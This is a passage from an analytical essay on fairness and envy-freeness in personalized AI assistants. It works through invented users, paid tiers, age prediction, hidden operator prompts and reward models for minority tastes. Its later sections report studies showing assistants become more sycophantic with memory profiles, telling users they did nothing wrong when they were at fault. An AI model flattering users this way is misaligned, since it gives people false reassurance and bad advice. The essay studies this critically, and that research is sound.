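Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, show that requiring every provider to publish a single policy for all users can leave everyone worse off. Such a rule might otherwise appeal because private memories and hidden instructions make treatment hard to compare. In their model, several providers with aims of their own first commit to policies, and each user then goes to the provider that serves her best. In one version of the game, a provider can offer each user a different policy, and she sees only those meant for her. In the other, it must offer everybody the same public policy.

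An example adapted from their proof shows what can go wrong. One of twenty investments will pay off, and both providers know which. Ruth and Omar each value picking it at 1, picking a wrong one at 0 and staying out at 0.1. Without information, a guess is worth only 1/20, so they stay out. Provider A earns 0.25 if Ruth picks correctly and 0.75 if Omar stays out. Provider B earns 0.25 if Omar picks correctly and 0.75 if Ruth stays out.

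| Policies | Ruth, Omar | Provider A, provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Public, both providers silent | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Tailored, A informs Ruth | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Tailored, A informs Ruth and B informs Omar | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With public policies, neither provider gains by breaking the silence. If A published the answer, Omar would learn it too, and A's earnings would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. With tailored policies, A can tell only Ruth and earn 1. Omar then envies Ruth, and B has a reason to inform him. Both users end up with the answer, and the providers earn less than when they kept quiet.

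The general theorem requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a sum of separate parts, one per user. It also requires each user's interests to be roughly a weighted mix, with no negative weights, of what some of the providers want from her. No provider has to share any user's aims. Under these conditions, in every stable outcome, tailored policies give every user nearly what a perfectly aligned provider could give her using the information the providers have in common. If Ruth were doing worse, a provider could gain by improving her policy without changing Omar's. The guarantee still holds if a new user with unusual interests arrives, though such an arrival can ruin the outcome for existing users when policies are public.

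This guarantee covers how well each user does, but it doesn't rule out envy. Omar's policy might draw on information that only one provider has, and Ruth might prefer it to her own. She couldn't find out, because she sees only the policies made for her.

Public policies can work well under a stronger condition, in which each provider's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of the users' own satisfaction. A public policy can then begin by asking each user which of several branches she wants. Collina and colleagues prove that she gains nothing by claiming to be someone else, because the branch written for her is the best one for her. Every user chooses from the same menu, so the policy also removes envy. Asking the question uses one message of the conversation, so the guarantee is strong only if losing that message matters little.

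They tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The weaker condition fitted well, while the errors for the stronger one were about 40% larger. But they used the models' predicted survey answers to represent the providers' interests, and those answers are little evidence of what a company that sells subscriptions or advertising wants from its users.

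The theorem also assumes that Ruth knows how each provider would treat her and can move freely to the best one. After two years with one assistant, moving means leaving behind everything it has learned about her, so a rival has to offer a much better policy to attract her. Exports like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would make moving easier, provided they include the inferred entries as well as the ones she typed.

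## One deployment judged under each definition

To compare the definitions on a single arrangement, take three other invented users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose circumstances stay the same throughout.

Ana's landlord wants to raise her rent, and she asks her assistant how to reply. She values a response at 3 points. It is worth 2 more if it uses her facts, such as the date her lease ends, and 4 less if it uses someone else's, because advice about the wrong lease is worse than general advice. A full answer is worth 3 more than a short one, and the large model's answer is worth 2 more than the small model's. We treat this request as typical of everything she asks and ignore chance.

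Ana's assistant has the facts about her but gives her short answers from the small model, so they are worth 5 to her. Ben gets full answers from the large model. His latest request was for a marathon training plan. That plan is worth 1 to Ana because she doesn't run.

| What Ana takes over from Ben | Calculation | Value to Ana | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 2 | 5 | |
| His actual response to his own request | | 1 | none |
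| His whole policy, with his facts | 3 − 4 + 3 + 2 | 4 | none |
| His policy, with her facts kept | 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 10 | 5 |
| His model alone | 3 + 2 + 2 | 7 | 2 |
| His length setting alone | 3 + 2 + 3 | 8 | 3 |

Whether Ana keeps her own facts makes the biggest difference. Replacing them with Ben's lowers her total by 6 points, the 2 she loses plus the penalty of 4, while his model and length setting together add only 5. Swapping whole policies would therefore reveal her envy only if his model and length setting were worth more than 6 points to her. Comparing their responses to the same question about rent would also hide her envy, as with the two cover letters.

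An auditor who can't separate facts from instructions could avoid this problem by using requests for which the facts don't matter. If Ana asks how inflation is measured, her own response is worth 3 and a response from Ben's whole policy is worth 8, so her envy is again 5. But with only these requests, the auditor wouldn't detect an assistant that is careless only about personal matters.

Ana may also be able to change the length setting herself. Suppose finding the control and trying it out takes effort that she counts as a loss of 1. She would then have 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 8 if the company had set up her account like Ben's, so her remaining complaint about the setting is 1. Her envy of Ben's policy falls from 5 to 3, of which 2 is for the model and 1 is for her effort. If she counted the effort as a loss of 4, she wouldn't bother, and her complaint would still be 3. In general, the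 remaining complaint is the smaller of the gain from the new setting and the loss from the effort.

### The same short answers for Chloe

Chloe has the large model and gets short answers. She values short answers as much as Ana values full ones, and their tastes are otherwise the same, so her total is 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10. Ben's tastes match Ana's. The table shows the total each person would get with their own facts but with each person's model and length setting.

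| | Ana's | Ben's | Chloe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Value to Ben | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Value to Chloe | 8 | 7 | 10 |

Ana envies Ben by 5 and Chloe by 2. Ben and Chloe have what they want and envy nobody. Ana and Chloe both get short answers, which suit Chloe but are unfair to Ana. An auditor who checked only for equal length would report that the company treats Ana and Chloe alike and makes an exception for Ben.

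The company could remove the envy by giving everyone what Ben has, but Chloe would fall from 10 to 7. If it changed only Ana's treatment, giving her the large model and full answers, all three would have 10 and nobody would envy anybody. Giving Ana only one of the two would leave some envy. With full answers from the small model, she would have 8 and still envy Ben by 2. With short answers from the large model, she would have 7, stop envying Chloe and envy Ben by 3.

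### When the parts and the whole disagree

In Ana's case, the gain from Ben's policy is the sum of the gains from its parts, 2 for the model and 3 for the length. This need not be so. Let m be what she would gain from his model alone, h what she would gain from his handling instructions alone, and w what she would gain from both, with her facts kept throughout. Then

w = m + h + k,

where k is whatever the two add or lose by coming together. The table shows the original case and two variations.

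| Case | Model alone | Length alone | Both | What Ana envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up | 7 | 8 | 10 | model, length and policy |
| The parts help only together | 5 | 5 | 10 | policy only |
| Ana dislikes full answers | 7 | 2 | 4 | model only |

The large model and full answers might help Ana only together, if the small model's full answers are mostly padding and the large model's extra knowledge doesn't fit into two sentences. Ana then gains nothing from either change alone and 5 from both. A company that tested its models and its settings separately would find no envy, even though Ana would prefer Ben's policy to her own. It would also be impossible to say how much of the 5 is due to the model.

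If Ben's full answers lower the value to Ana by 3 and his model raises it by 2, his policy is worth 4 to her, compared with 5 for her own. She envies his model but not his policy, so passing the test for policies doesn't guarantee passing the test for models, even when the parts simply add up (k = 0). In the other direction, if Ana envies neither the model nor the instructions, then m and h are at most 0, so w can't be positive as long as k is also at most 0.

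Some evidence suggests that a model's value can depend on a length setting. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, identified 115 test questions that small models answered correctly more often than large ones. He then gave them to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, which set a 50-word limit for maths problems. His figures imply the following rates of correct answers.

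| | No limit on length | Told to be brief |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |

Suppose Ana cares only about correct answers to questions like these and has a small model that keeps its answers brief. Removing the length limit would gain her 3.1 points, switching to a large model would lose her 14.8, and doing both would lose her 41.1. She would therefore envy Ben's length setting, but not his model or his policy as a whole. On the maths word problems among the 115, small models led by 13.1 points without the limit, but large models led by 7.7 points with it.

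These questions are unusual because Hakim chose them, from a set of 1,485, for the small models' wins over the large ones. The large models did better on 715 of the others. Since the chosen questions were ones the large models had failed, almost any new wording would probably have raised those models' scores somewhat. The result shows that model and length can interact, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

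Other definitions of fairness also give different results for a system and its components. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies systems whose components each treat similar people similarly. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement on half of their visits to a website. A grocer bids on 80% of the first person's visits and 20% of the second's, perhaps for good reasons, and always outbids the employer. The first person sees the job advertisement on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of visits and the second on 40%, although the employer treated them identically. If the website instead tosses a coin to choose an advertiser and lets that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement, both people see the job advertisement on 25% of visits. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair separately can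 form a fair system. Their definition concerns similar treatment rather than people's preferences, and their advertisers compete for one space, which a model and a length setting don't. But their practical conclusion that testing components separately can't settle whether the whole is fair applies here too.

Testing every combination would take three swaps for a model and one setting, but 1,023 for ten separate features.

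The choice of definition also affects who should get a scarce model. Suppose the company can run the large model for only two of the three users, but can give everyone the length they like. If Ben gets the weaker model, he has 8 and envies Ana, whose policy would give him 10. The same is true of Ana if she gets it. If Chloe gets it, she has 8, but Ben's policy is worth only 7 to her because of its full answers, so nobody envies anyone's policy. Comparing policies therefore favours giving the weaker model to Chloe, because her tastes are unusual. Comparing models shows that she would gain 2 from the large model, the same as Ana or Ben would.

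### Six kinds of personalization

The next table applies the definitions to six common reasons for different treatment. In every row except the one on requested tone, Ana would rather not have the treatment named, Ben doesn't have it, and their accounts have no other relevant differences. In the row on paid tiers, Ben pays and Ana doesn't. "Fails" means that there is envy under that comparison. The first column compares responses to the same request, and the second holds Ana's facts fixed.

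| Reason for the difference | Responses | Response policy | Underlying model | Memory and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested tone | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Simplification from an inferred trait | fails | disputed | passes | fails |
| Paid tier | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Hidden operator prompt | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Memory switched off | passes | disputed | passes | disputed |
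| Age-based limits | fails | disputed | disputed | disputed |

A requested tone passes everywhere because Ana asked for it and can change it.

**Simplification.** Suppose the software has guessed from Ana's spelling that she reads at a basic level. If the auditor treats this entry as a fact about Ana and leaves it with her, she still gets simple answers under Ben's policy and doesn't envy him. If the auditor moves the entry with the policy, she does envy him. The case for moving it is strong when the guess is wrong, because Ana's facts were kept with her to preserve what is true of her. The auditor may have to ask her whether the guess is right. In the last column, the arrangement fails until Ana has seen the guess and chosen to keep it. The underlying model passes unless the company trained the guess into an adapter for her.

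**Paid tier.** The four verdicts depend on whether Ben's bundle includes the price he pays, and a price usually buys several things. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October the main paid plans used GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while Free and Go used GPT-6 Luna. (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, like the model list cited at the start, names the older GPT-5.6 Luna instead.) In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro users choose how much thought goes into each response, and a single Think button for free users. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) adds that free accounts have more limited memory, can use less text at once and may show advertisements below the responses.

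An auditor can miss envy by comparing the full subscription price with each part of the package separately. Suppose the subscription costs Ana the equivalent of 3 points per response, and the better model and the extra settings each add 2 points. Neither is worth the price alone, but together they are worth 4 points. An auditor who counts the price should therefore subtract it once from the value of the whole package. If Ana would pay that price but her employer won't let her upgrade, her complaint amounts to 1 point per response.

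The slider may add less than it seems to. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* questions whether such controls help people, since users largely ignored ChatGPT's earlier model menu. If Ben never touches his slider, Ana has no reason to envy his setting, though she might use the control well if she had it. Her own settings can also take more work to maintain. OpenAI warns that when a chat fills up and continues from a summary, the summary may omit an earlier instruction. If Ana asked for full answers only at the start of the chat, she may have to ask again, and she would reach that point sooner on a plan with less room.

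A difference in length can also come from the model, and swapping settings won't detect that. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated GPT-6 Luna at the end of October to be briefer and less flattering, but had not changed the main paid model. On OpenAI's health questions, the average response shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. The score, which OpenAI adjusts for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna.

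Free users were thus close to Ana's position. They got shorter answers from a smaller model, but their settings hadn't changed. If a free user copied a subscriber's settings, she would still have the model OpenAI had made briefer. Swapping models would change both the length and the accuracy of her answers. Some people prefer shorter, less flattering answers, so the figures don't show how many free users would want to swap.

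How much Ana would gain from a better model also depends on what she asks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 71.7% on understanding images, against 47.4% for GPT-6, Exame reported. The gain was smaller on finding information online, from 54.4% to 64.5%. OpenAI didn't compare Sol with Luna in these figures, but a subscriber who photographs food labels evidently got more from the upgrade from GPT-6 to Sol than one who mostly looks things up.

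**Hidden operator prompt.** The verdicts here are for a case in which Ana and Ben are customers of the same bank, and the bank's hidden instructions make the assistant more cautious with her. If the instructions make it equally cautious with all the bank's customers, none of them envies another. Ana may still envy Ben if he isn't a customer and asks the ordinary consumer version of the assistant the same questions. Whether that envy counts depends on whose treatment should be compared. Do and colleagues compare the users of one recommender system, which for an assistant could mean one bank's customers or everyone who uses the same model. If Ana's complaint is against the bank, its customers seem to be the right group, because the bank doesn't decide how the model's developer treats other people. If the developer requires the caution only when a bank deploys the model, it is better to compare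 everyone who uses the model.

**Memory switched off.** Without memory, Ana's short answer from the small model is worth 3 to her, not 5. Suppose Ben has the same model and length but has memory on. An answer based on his facts would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, so she doesn't envy his response. Swapping their policies while keeping her own facts doesn't show envy either, because the assistant has stored no facts about her. That comparison finds envy only if the auditor fills in the facts the assistant would have stored, which raises the value to 5. The auditor would then be testing an account that doesn't exist, though this seems reasonable when the purpose is to measure what she loses.

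Memory and settings are disputed because Ana's complaint depends on who turned memory off. If her employer did, she has a complaint of size 2. If she did so herself because she values keeping her lease private at more than 2, she has no complaint unless the company could have offered the same benefit with less disclosure.

ChatGPT changes what a user can get based on an estimate of her age. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, her hours of activity and the age she gave. If the system can't tell, it treats her as under 18. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* lists the content that OpenAI then tries to limit, including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent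 role play.

Suppose Ana is 40, writes crime novels late at night, and has just opened her account. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported that several adult subscribers had ended up in the teenage version, and suggested that new accounts and night-time use were among the risk factors. If Ana and Ben ask for the same gory chapter and only he gets it, Ana envies Ben under the definition that compares responses.

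For response policies, the dispute is whether the estimated age stays with her. If it does, the limits stay too and the envy disappears. But if the software defaults to under 18 because it can't determine her age, the estimate is in effect an instruction for handling uncertainty, so it should move. For a user who really is 16, the age is a fact, and the auditor could leave it in place and still count the limits as treatment, as with the nurse's easier access to information about doses.

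For underlying models, the question is again whether safeguards count as part of the model, as it was with Fable and Mythos. The published accounts describe extra protections for teenagers, not different weights, so Ana envies Ben's model only if safeguards count as part of it.

The last disputed verdict, on memory and settings, depends on the burden of correcting the mistake. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟* explains that an adult may be able to verify her age through an outside company, Persona, which can ask for a live picture of her face, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI doesn't receive them. Ana arguably has the same options as Ben, since any adult may verify, but if the software guessed Ben's age correctly, he got the unrestricted version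 without having to verify it.

Suppose the unrestricted version is worth 4 points more to Ana than the one she got, and the age check is a burden of 1 point. She will take the check, and she envies Ben by 1 point. If handing over her passport is a burden of 5 points, she will refuse and envy him by 4. A 16-year-old who values the unrestricted chapter as much as Ana does can't remove the limits by proving her age, so she also envies Ben by 4 points, however good the reasons for the limits are.

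## What the envy test misses under every definition

The 16-year-old in the last example envies Ben even if the company is right to refuse the chapter. Users can also get bad service without envying anyone. Choosing a different bundle solves neither problem, because all four versions of the test compare users only with one another and rely on whatever each user prefers.

### The same for everyone, and nothing for one

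*Envy-Free but Still Unfair* (Aird, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical service that recommends five items to each of 100 users. Ninety-nine users like only blue items, and one likes only red items. Each item is worth 1 to a user who likes its colour and 0 to any other user. The first three rows of the table are the paper's examples. The fourth row and the last column are additions. The last column compares each bundle with five items drawn at random from a catalogue that is half red, which would be worth 2.5 on average.

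| What people receive | Value to a blue user | Value to the red user | Who envies | Who would do better with a random five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 4 blue and 1 red | 4 | 1 | nobody | the red user |
| Everyone gets 5 blue | 5 | 0 | nobody | the red user |
| Each gets 2 of the right colour and 3 of the wrong one | 2 | 2 | everybody | everybody |
| Each gets 5 of the right colour | 5 | 5 | nobody | nobody |

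A provider that looked only at envy and total value would choose the second row over the first. The total rises from 397 to 495, and nobody envies anybody in either row, but the red user loses the one item she liked. Identical bundles would prevent envy whatever her tastes were. Aird and colleagues attribute her lack of envy to her unusual tastes, but those only explain why she gets nothing she likes.

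In the third row, everyone does equally well and everyone is envious. Aird and colleagues call this perfect fairness and conclude that envy is not, in general, an appropriate measure for recommendations. That conclusion seems too strong, because the envy points to a real fault. The red user gets three blue items that are worthless to her and that any blue user would like to have. The second row is a stronger objection to the envy test, because the test detects no problem there.

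An assistant that answered everyone in English, whatever language they wrote in, would have the same fault. Someone who reads only Portuguese would get nothing from it but would have no reason to prefer anyone else's responses, response policy, model or settings.

In *Absence of envy does not imply fairness* (1997), the economist Holcombe argued that an outcome is fair only if a fair procedure produced it. In his example, Caruso and Tuesday share some bananas and coconuts. Tuesday makes two piles and Caruso picks one. Because Tuesday knows Caruso's tastes, she can make a pile that he will only just prefer and keep most of the benefit for herself.

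Suppose there are twelve coconuts and twelve bananas. Caruso values a coconut at 2 and a banana at 1, and Tuesday values them the other way round. If Tuesday divides the fruit and puts ten coconuts in one pile, Caruso chooses that pile, because it is worth 20 to him and the rest is worth 16. She keeps twelve bananas and two coconuts, worth 26 to her. If Caruso had divided the fruit, he could have kept a share worth 26 to him and left her one worth 20 to her. Neither envies the other in either case, yet each would rather be the one who divides.

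A provider with a detailed memory of its users is in Tuesday's position. It could work out the cheapest service that each user will put up with, then tailor it so closely that nobody else would want it. This would pass the envy test, because the test compares Ruth with Omar and never with the company.

Berliant, Dunz and Thomson replied in *On the Fairness Literature* that economists had long known about the divider's advantage and had developed tests other than envy-freeness, including a family that compares each person's bundle with an equal share of everything. Holcombe wrote a rejoinder, again titled *Absence of Envy Does Not Imply Fairness*, pointing out that his critics had not disputed that claim.

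Kolm (1996), in *Playing Fair with Fairness*, defended the test more firmly. He held that it matters mainly because it amounts to equal liberty in the basic case, and that the usual objections are either misconceived or already answered by justified extensions of the principle. His defence works well when people choose for themselves. If all 100 users could pick from the same catalogue, the red user would take five red items. But nobody chose anything in the second row, so we can't infer anything about anyone's liberty from the absence of envy. The same is true of an assistant's inferred settings and hidden prompts, which users don't choose.

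### A minimum and a best case

Do and colleagues claim less for the test than Kolm does, offering it as a "complementary diagnosis", which allows for other checks. A check for equal benefit would detect the inequality in the second row, where blue users get 5 and the red user gets 0. But if everyone received five green items that nobody liked, the arrangement would pass the checks for equal outputs, equal benefit and envy.

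One remedy is a guaranteed minimum. Let r be a reference service that the provider could give anybody. The requirement is that, for every user i,

U_i(b_i) ≥ U_i(r).

Like the envy test, this compares two things on one person's own scale. The random five in the table serve as r, and only the fourth row gives everyone at least that much. For an assistant, r could be the same model with no personal data. That would protect Ruth from a profile that makes her replies worse, but it wouldn't help the person who reads only Portuguese if the reference service also answers in English. Some minimum standards therefore have to specify content, such as a reply in a language the user can read and a correct answer about whether two medicines are safe together. Regulators or providers would have to choose these standards, but they wouldn't need to measure anybody's contentment.

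A more demanding remedy compares each user's bundle with b_i*, the best one that the provider could give her:

U_i(b_i) ≥ U_i(b_i*) − δ.

If this requirement holds for everyone, and the provider could give Ruth what Omar has, she can't envy him by more than δ. This result extends the argument by Do and colleagues that ideal personalization creates no envy. Identical poor service also fails the requirement, so one might wonder why anyone would still test for envy.

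Nobody knows what b_i* is, so a company can always say that a better service would be impossible or too expensive. It can't say so nearly as easily about a service it already gives Omar. Envy is therefore good evidence that the company could have done better for Ruth, unless the service uses something scarce, but a lack of envy is poor evidence that it couldn't have.

### Unusual tastes

People with unusual tastes are especially likely to get poor service that no one else gets. Part of the problem is reward models, which score replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use the scores to train assistants or to pick the best of several drafts. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such models picked whichever of two replies a user preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

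One simulated population had 100 users whose tastes were different mixtures of ten existing reward models. Its minority was the 15% whose choices the others were least likely to share. The other population had 500 users who each liked one style of reply. Sixty per cent liked an academic style, 25% liked a business style, and three minority styles had 5% each. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

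| Reward model | Mixed tastes: minority, majority | Single styles: minority, majority |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7, 87.9 | 31.5, 78.8 |
| P-RLHF, with an embedding for each user | 70.3, 89.3 | 69.7, 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0, 91.1 | 74.5, 78.7 |
| P-RLHF with further training on minority data only | 86.7, 74.5 | 82.7, 49.4 |

In the second population, a single model for everyone served minority users worse than random choice would have. P-RLHF, which trains an embedding for each user, helped them greatly but left a gap. Two other personalized methods served the minority in the first population worse than the single model did, scoring 50.3% and 34.0%. Personalizing a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns uncommon tastes, because most of the training data still comes from people with common ones.

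Zhao and colleagues didn't test for envy, but the 49.4% in the last row is evidence that a model fitted to one group can suit another very badly. Someone who likes replies in verse probably wouldn't want the model fitted to someone who likes academic prose, so she could get poor service without envying anyone. One request was for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, and the simulated user preferred a rhyming answer. P-RLHF's scores imply a 2% chance that she would choose the rhyme, while PAFO's imply 66%.

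PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the gap in scores that the relevant specialist would give each pair of replies. The developer needs to know people's groups only during training. In both populations, PAFO's accuracy was almost five points higher than P-RLHF's for the minority and slightly higher for the majority. Giving the minority's data more weight also raised minority accuracy, but in the second population it lowered majority accuracy by two points.

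So at least part of the minority's disadvantage under P-RLHF wasn't necessary to serve the majority well. How much avoidable disadvantage remains under PAFO depends on what counts as feasible. If the provider could give minority users their own specialist model, PAFO still leaves them eight points short of it in the second population. Zhao and colleagues rule that option out in practice because the provider would have to run several models and usually wouldn't know who belongs to which group. An auditor who compares users' service with the best feasible service should say whether she counted separate specialists as feasible.

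She could also check whether service gets worse as tastes get rarer, which can happen even if no user envies another. In the first population, with one model for everyone, accuracy in predicting a user's choices was on average 7.7 points higher for each ten-point rise in the share of other users who would make the same choices. PAFO reduced this difference to 4.2 points. The users were simulated and had fixed tastes, and predicting someone's choice more accurately may not improve the reply by the same amount.

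### Liking the worse reply

Users may not recognize a better bundle, though the envy test assumes they will. In Anthropic's market experiment, people whose agents used the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as equally fair. Users may also like replies that serve them badly, as when participants in the PRISM-X experiment rated more flattering models higher.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference in three collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where the user was right.

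The results diverged when the user made a mistaken claim about morals or a personal conflict. The difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. So not everyone likes undeserved agreement, and an audit for envy could reach opposite results depending on who is surveyed and how the question is put.

This matters more for a tailored assistant because stored information can make it more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as too agreeable if it didn't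 hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without context, and the change in percentage points when the model had a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
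| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had much more effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that profiles had more effect than history. A matching profile raised unwarranted agreement by about seven points, while past conversations without a profile raised it by only 1.7 to 2.6. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it slightly.

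*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers tested 18 models on 200 neutral questions, each with stored memories that included the user's beliefs or traits. The memories inappropriately biased the median model's answers in 97% of cases. But the researchers had used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues used real histories and found that the effect varied widely between models and was not significant in one, which suggests that developers can largely avoid the problem.

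Agreement that comes from memory is also harder to notice. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a belief from an old conversation can influence an answer even when the user's current request doesn't mention it. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a case in which the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have. For example, Ruth might write that she already told the assistant her doctor approved a diet, and the assistant might agree that she had.

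Suppose Ruth and Omar have each quarrelled with a friend, and both were mostly to blame. Ruth's assistant, which has a profile of her, tells her she did nothing wrong. Omar has memory off, and his assistant tells him to apologize. If both prefer the comforting reply, Omar envies Ruth and she doesn't envy him. The provider could remove the envy by flattering Omar too. The arrangement would then pass the envy test, although both would be getting bad advice.

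An assistant may also change the tastes its users judge it by. After a year of short answers, Ruth may no longer have the patience for long ones, and her own setting would then be part of the reason she doesn't want Omar's. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether personalization changes what people like, so this is a possibility with little evidence behind it.

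### What she would want if she knew

The usual repair is to replace people's actual preferences with informed ones. Let U_i^K(b) be the value that user i would place on bundle b if she knew a set of relevant facts K. The test becomes

U_i^K(b_i) ≥ U_i^K(b_j).

Telling people the missing fact before they choose works well when the fact is simple. If a seller in Anthropic's market learned that the stronger model had got a much better price for the same broken bike, she could say at once which model she would rather have had. An auditor could tell Ruth that the flattering reply she liked had passed over two errors in her business plan, then ask her to choose again. Information helps less when an assistant has shaped a person's tastes, because Ruth may understand exactly how she came to dislike long answers and still dislike them.

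The danger is that somebody else decides what Ruth would want. Suppose she shows her assistant a draft of her father's eulogy, and it tells her the draft is moving. An expert says honest criticism would have improved the draft. Ruth knows this and still prefers the kind reply. If the auditor counts her as envious of Omar's frank assistant, the audit measures the expert's preferences instead of hers.

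An auditor can reduce this risk by giving Ruth the information, keeping to facts that she can check, and accepting her answer. This takes time, so it is practical only when the stakes are high. Predicting her answer is quicker, but the auditor's own views can influence the prediction.

It may also help to ask Ruth about the rule before she sees any replies. She might say she wants her assistant to tell her when she is in the wrong, and later enjoy being told that she isn't. Both preferences are hers, but if she wishes she didn't enjoy the flattery, Dworkin's view of unwanted cravings gives the auditor a reason to follow the rule she chose that doesn't involve overruling her for her own good. Someone who says in advance that she wants comfort should get it, at least when no serious harm would follow.

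Providers face the same choice with people who don't want correction. In the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models given no user profile gave unwarranted agreement to 34.2% of messages from invented users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from those most open to it. A user who resists being contradicted can still need to know that a medicine is dangerous, even if some of this agreement may look like respect for what the user wants.

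If using an assistant has shaped Ruth's tastes, she could try longer answers for a month and then compare them with the ones she usually gets. The month might shape her tastes too, but she would at least be judging from experience of both. Her preferences from before she used an assistant aren't automatically better, because she may have learned something since.

### Envy with a good reason behind it

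Holcombe also made the opposite objection, that a fair arrangement may leave someone envious because some people may deserve more than others, for instance if they worked harder. With assistants, risk is the more common reason for a justified difference, as with ChatGPT's age limits and Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos 5.1. People restricted by either rule may sincerely prefer what others get.

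The table sets out what a provider should have to show before we accept such a difference.

| What the provider should show | Age limits | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| The fuller treatment could cause a specific harm | Some content may harm a child | Some help may let a user harm other people |
| The line follows the risk | The estimate usually gets people's ages right | Vetting separates researchers from likely attackers |
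| A narrower limit would not be enough | The limits leave homework and most fiction alone | The safeguards block only dangerous tasks |
| People on the wrong side by mistake can get across | Adults can prove their age without much trouble | Qualified researchers can apply wherever they work |

These conditions resemble the European test for indirect discrimination. As in that law, the provider should have to prove that it meets them, because it knows its error rates and Ruth doesn't. Each reason justifies only the difference it explains, so a worry about gory stories doesn't justify giving a teenager a weaker model for maths.

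Age limits mostly protect the users themselves, so they are paternalistic. Most people accept paternalism toward a child, whose preferences may be a poor guide to her interests, but not toward an adult whom the software has mistaken for a child. Vetted access protects other people, so even a well-informed user's preference for the unrestricted model can't settle whether she should have it.

A justification also has to weigh one person's loss against another's, which the envy test was designed to avoid. Take Ana, the 40-year-old crime writer, who loses 4 points when the software treats her as a teenager. Suppose a new account that the software can't place has a 10% chance of belonging to a child, and that a child with the unrestricted version would suffer a harm of H on the same scale. Restricting such accounts prevents more harm than it causes if

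0.1 × H > 0.9 × 4, that is, if H > 36.

If every adult can prove her age and the effort counts as a loss of 1, the threshold falls to 9, so an easy age check makes a cautious default much easier to defend. If adults find handing over a passport so burdensome that they refuse, they lose the full 4 and the threshold stays at 36. Nobody can measure H precisely, but a provider that restricts uncertain accounts has in effect assumed a value for it and should be willing to state it.

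Helping an attacker could do so much harm that refusing thousands of harmless users would be worthwhile. That supports some form of vetted access, but not every way of choosing whom to admit. If the only reason the vaccine researcher in Dubai can't get Mythos 5.1 is that her laboratory is outside the United States, Anthropic would have to show that her location makes misuse more likely or that it can't yet check foreign laboratories. The second reason would justify a delay while Anthropic learned how to check them, but not a permanent refusal.
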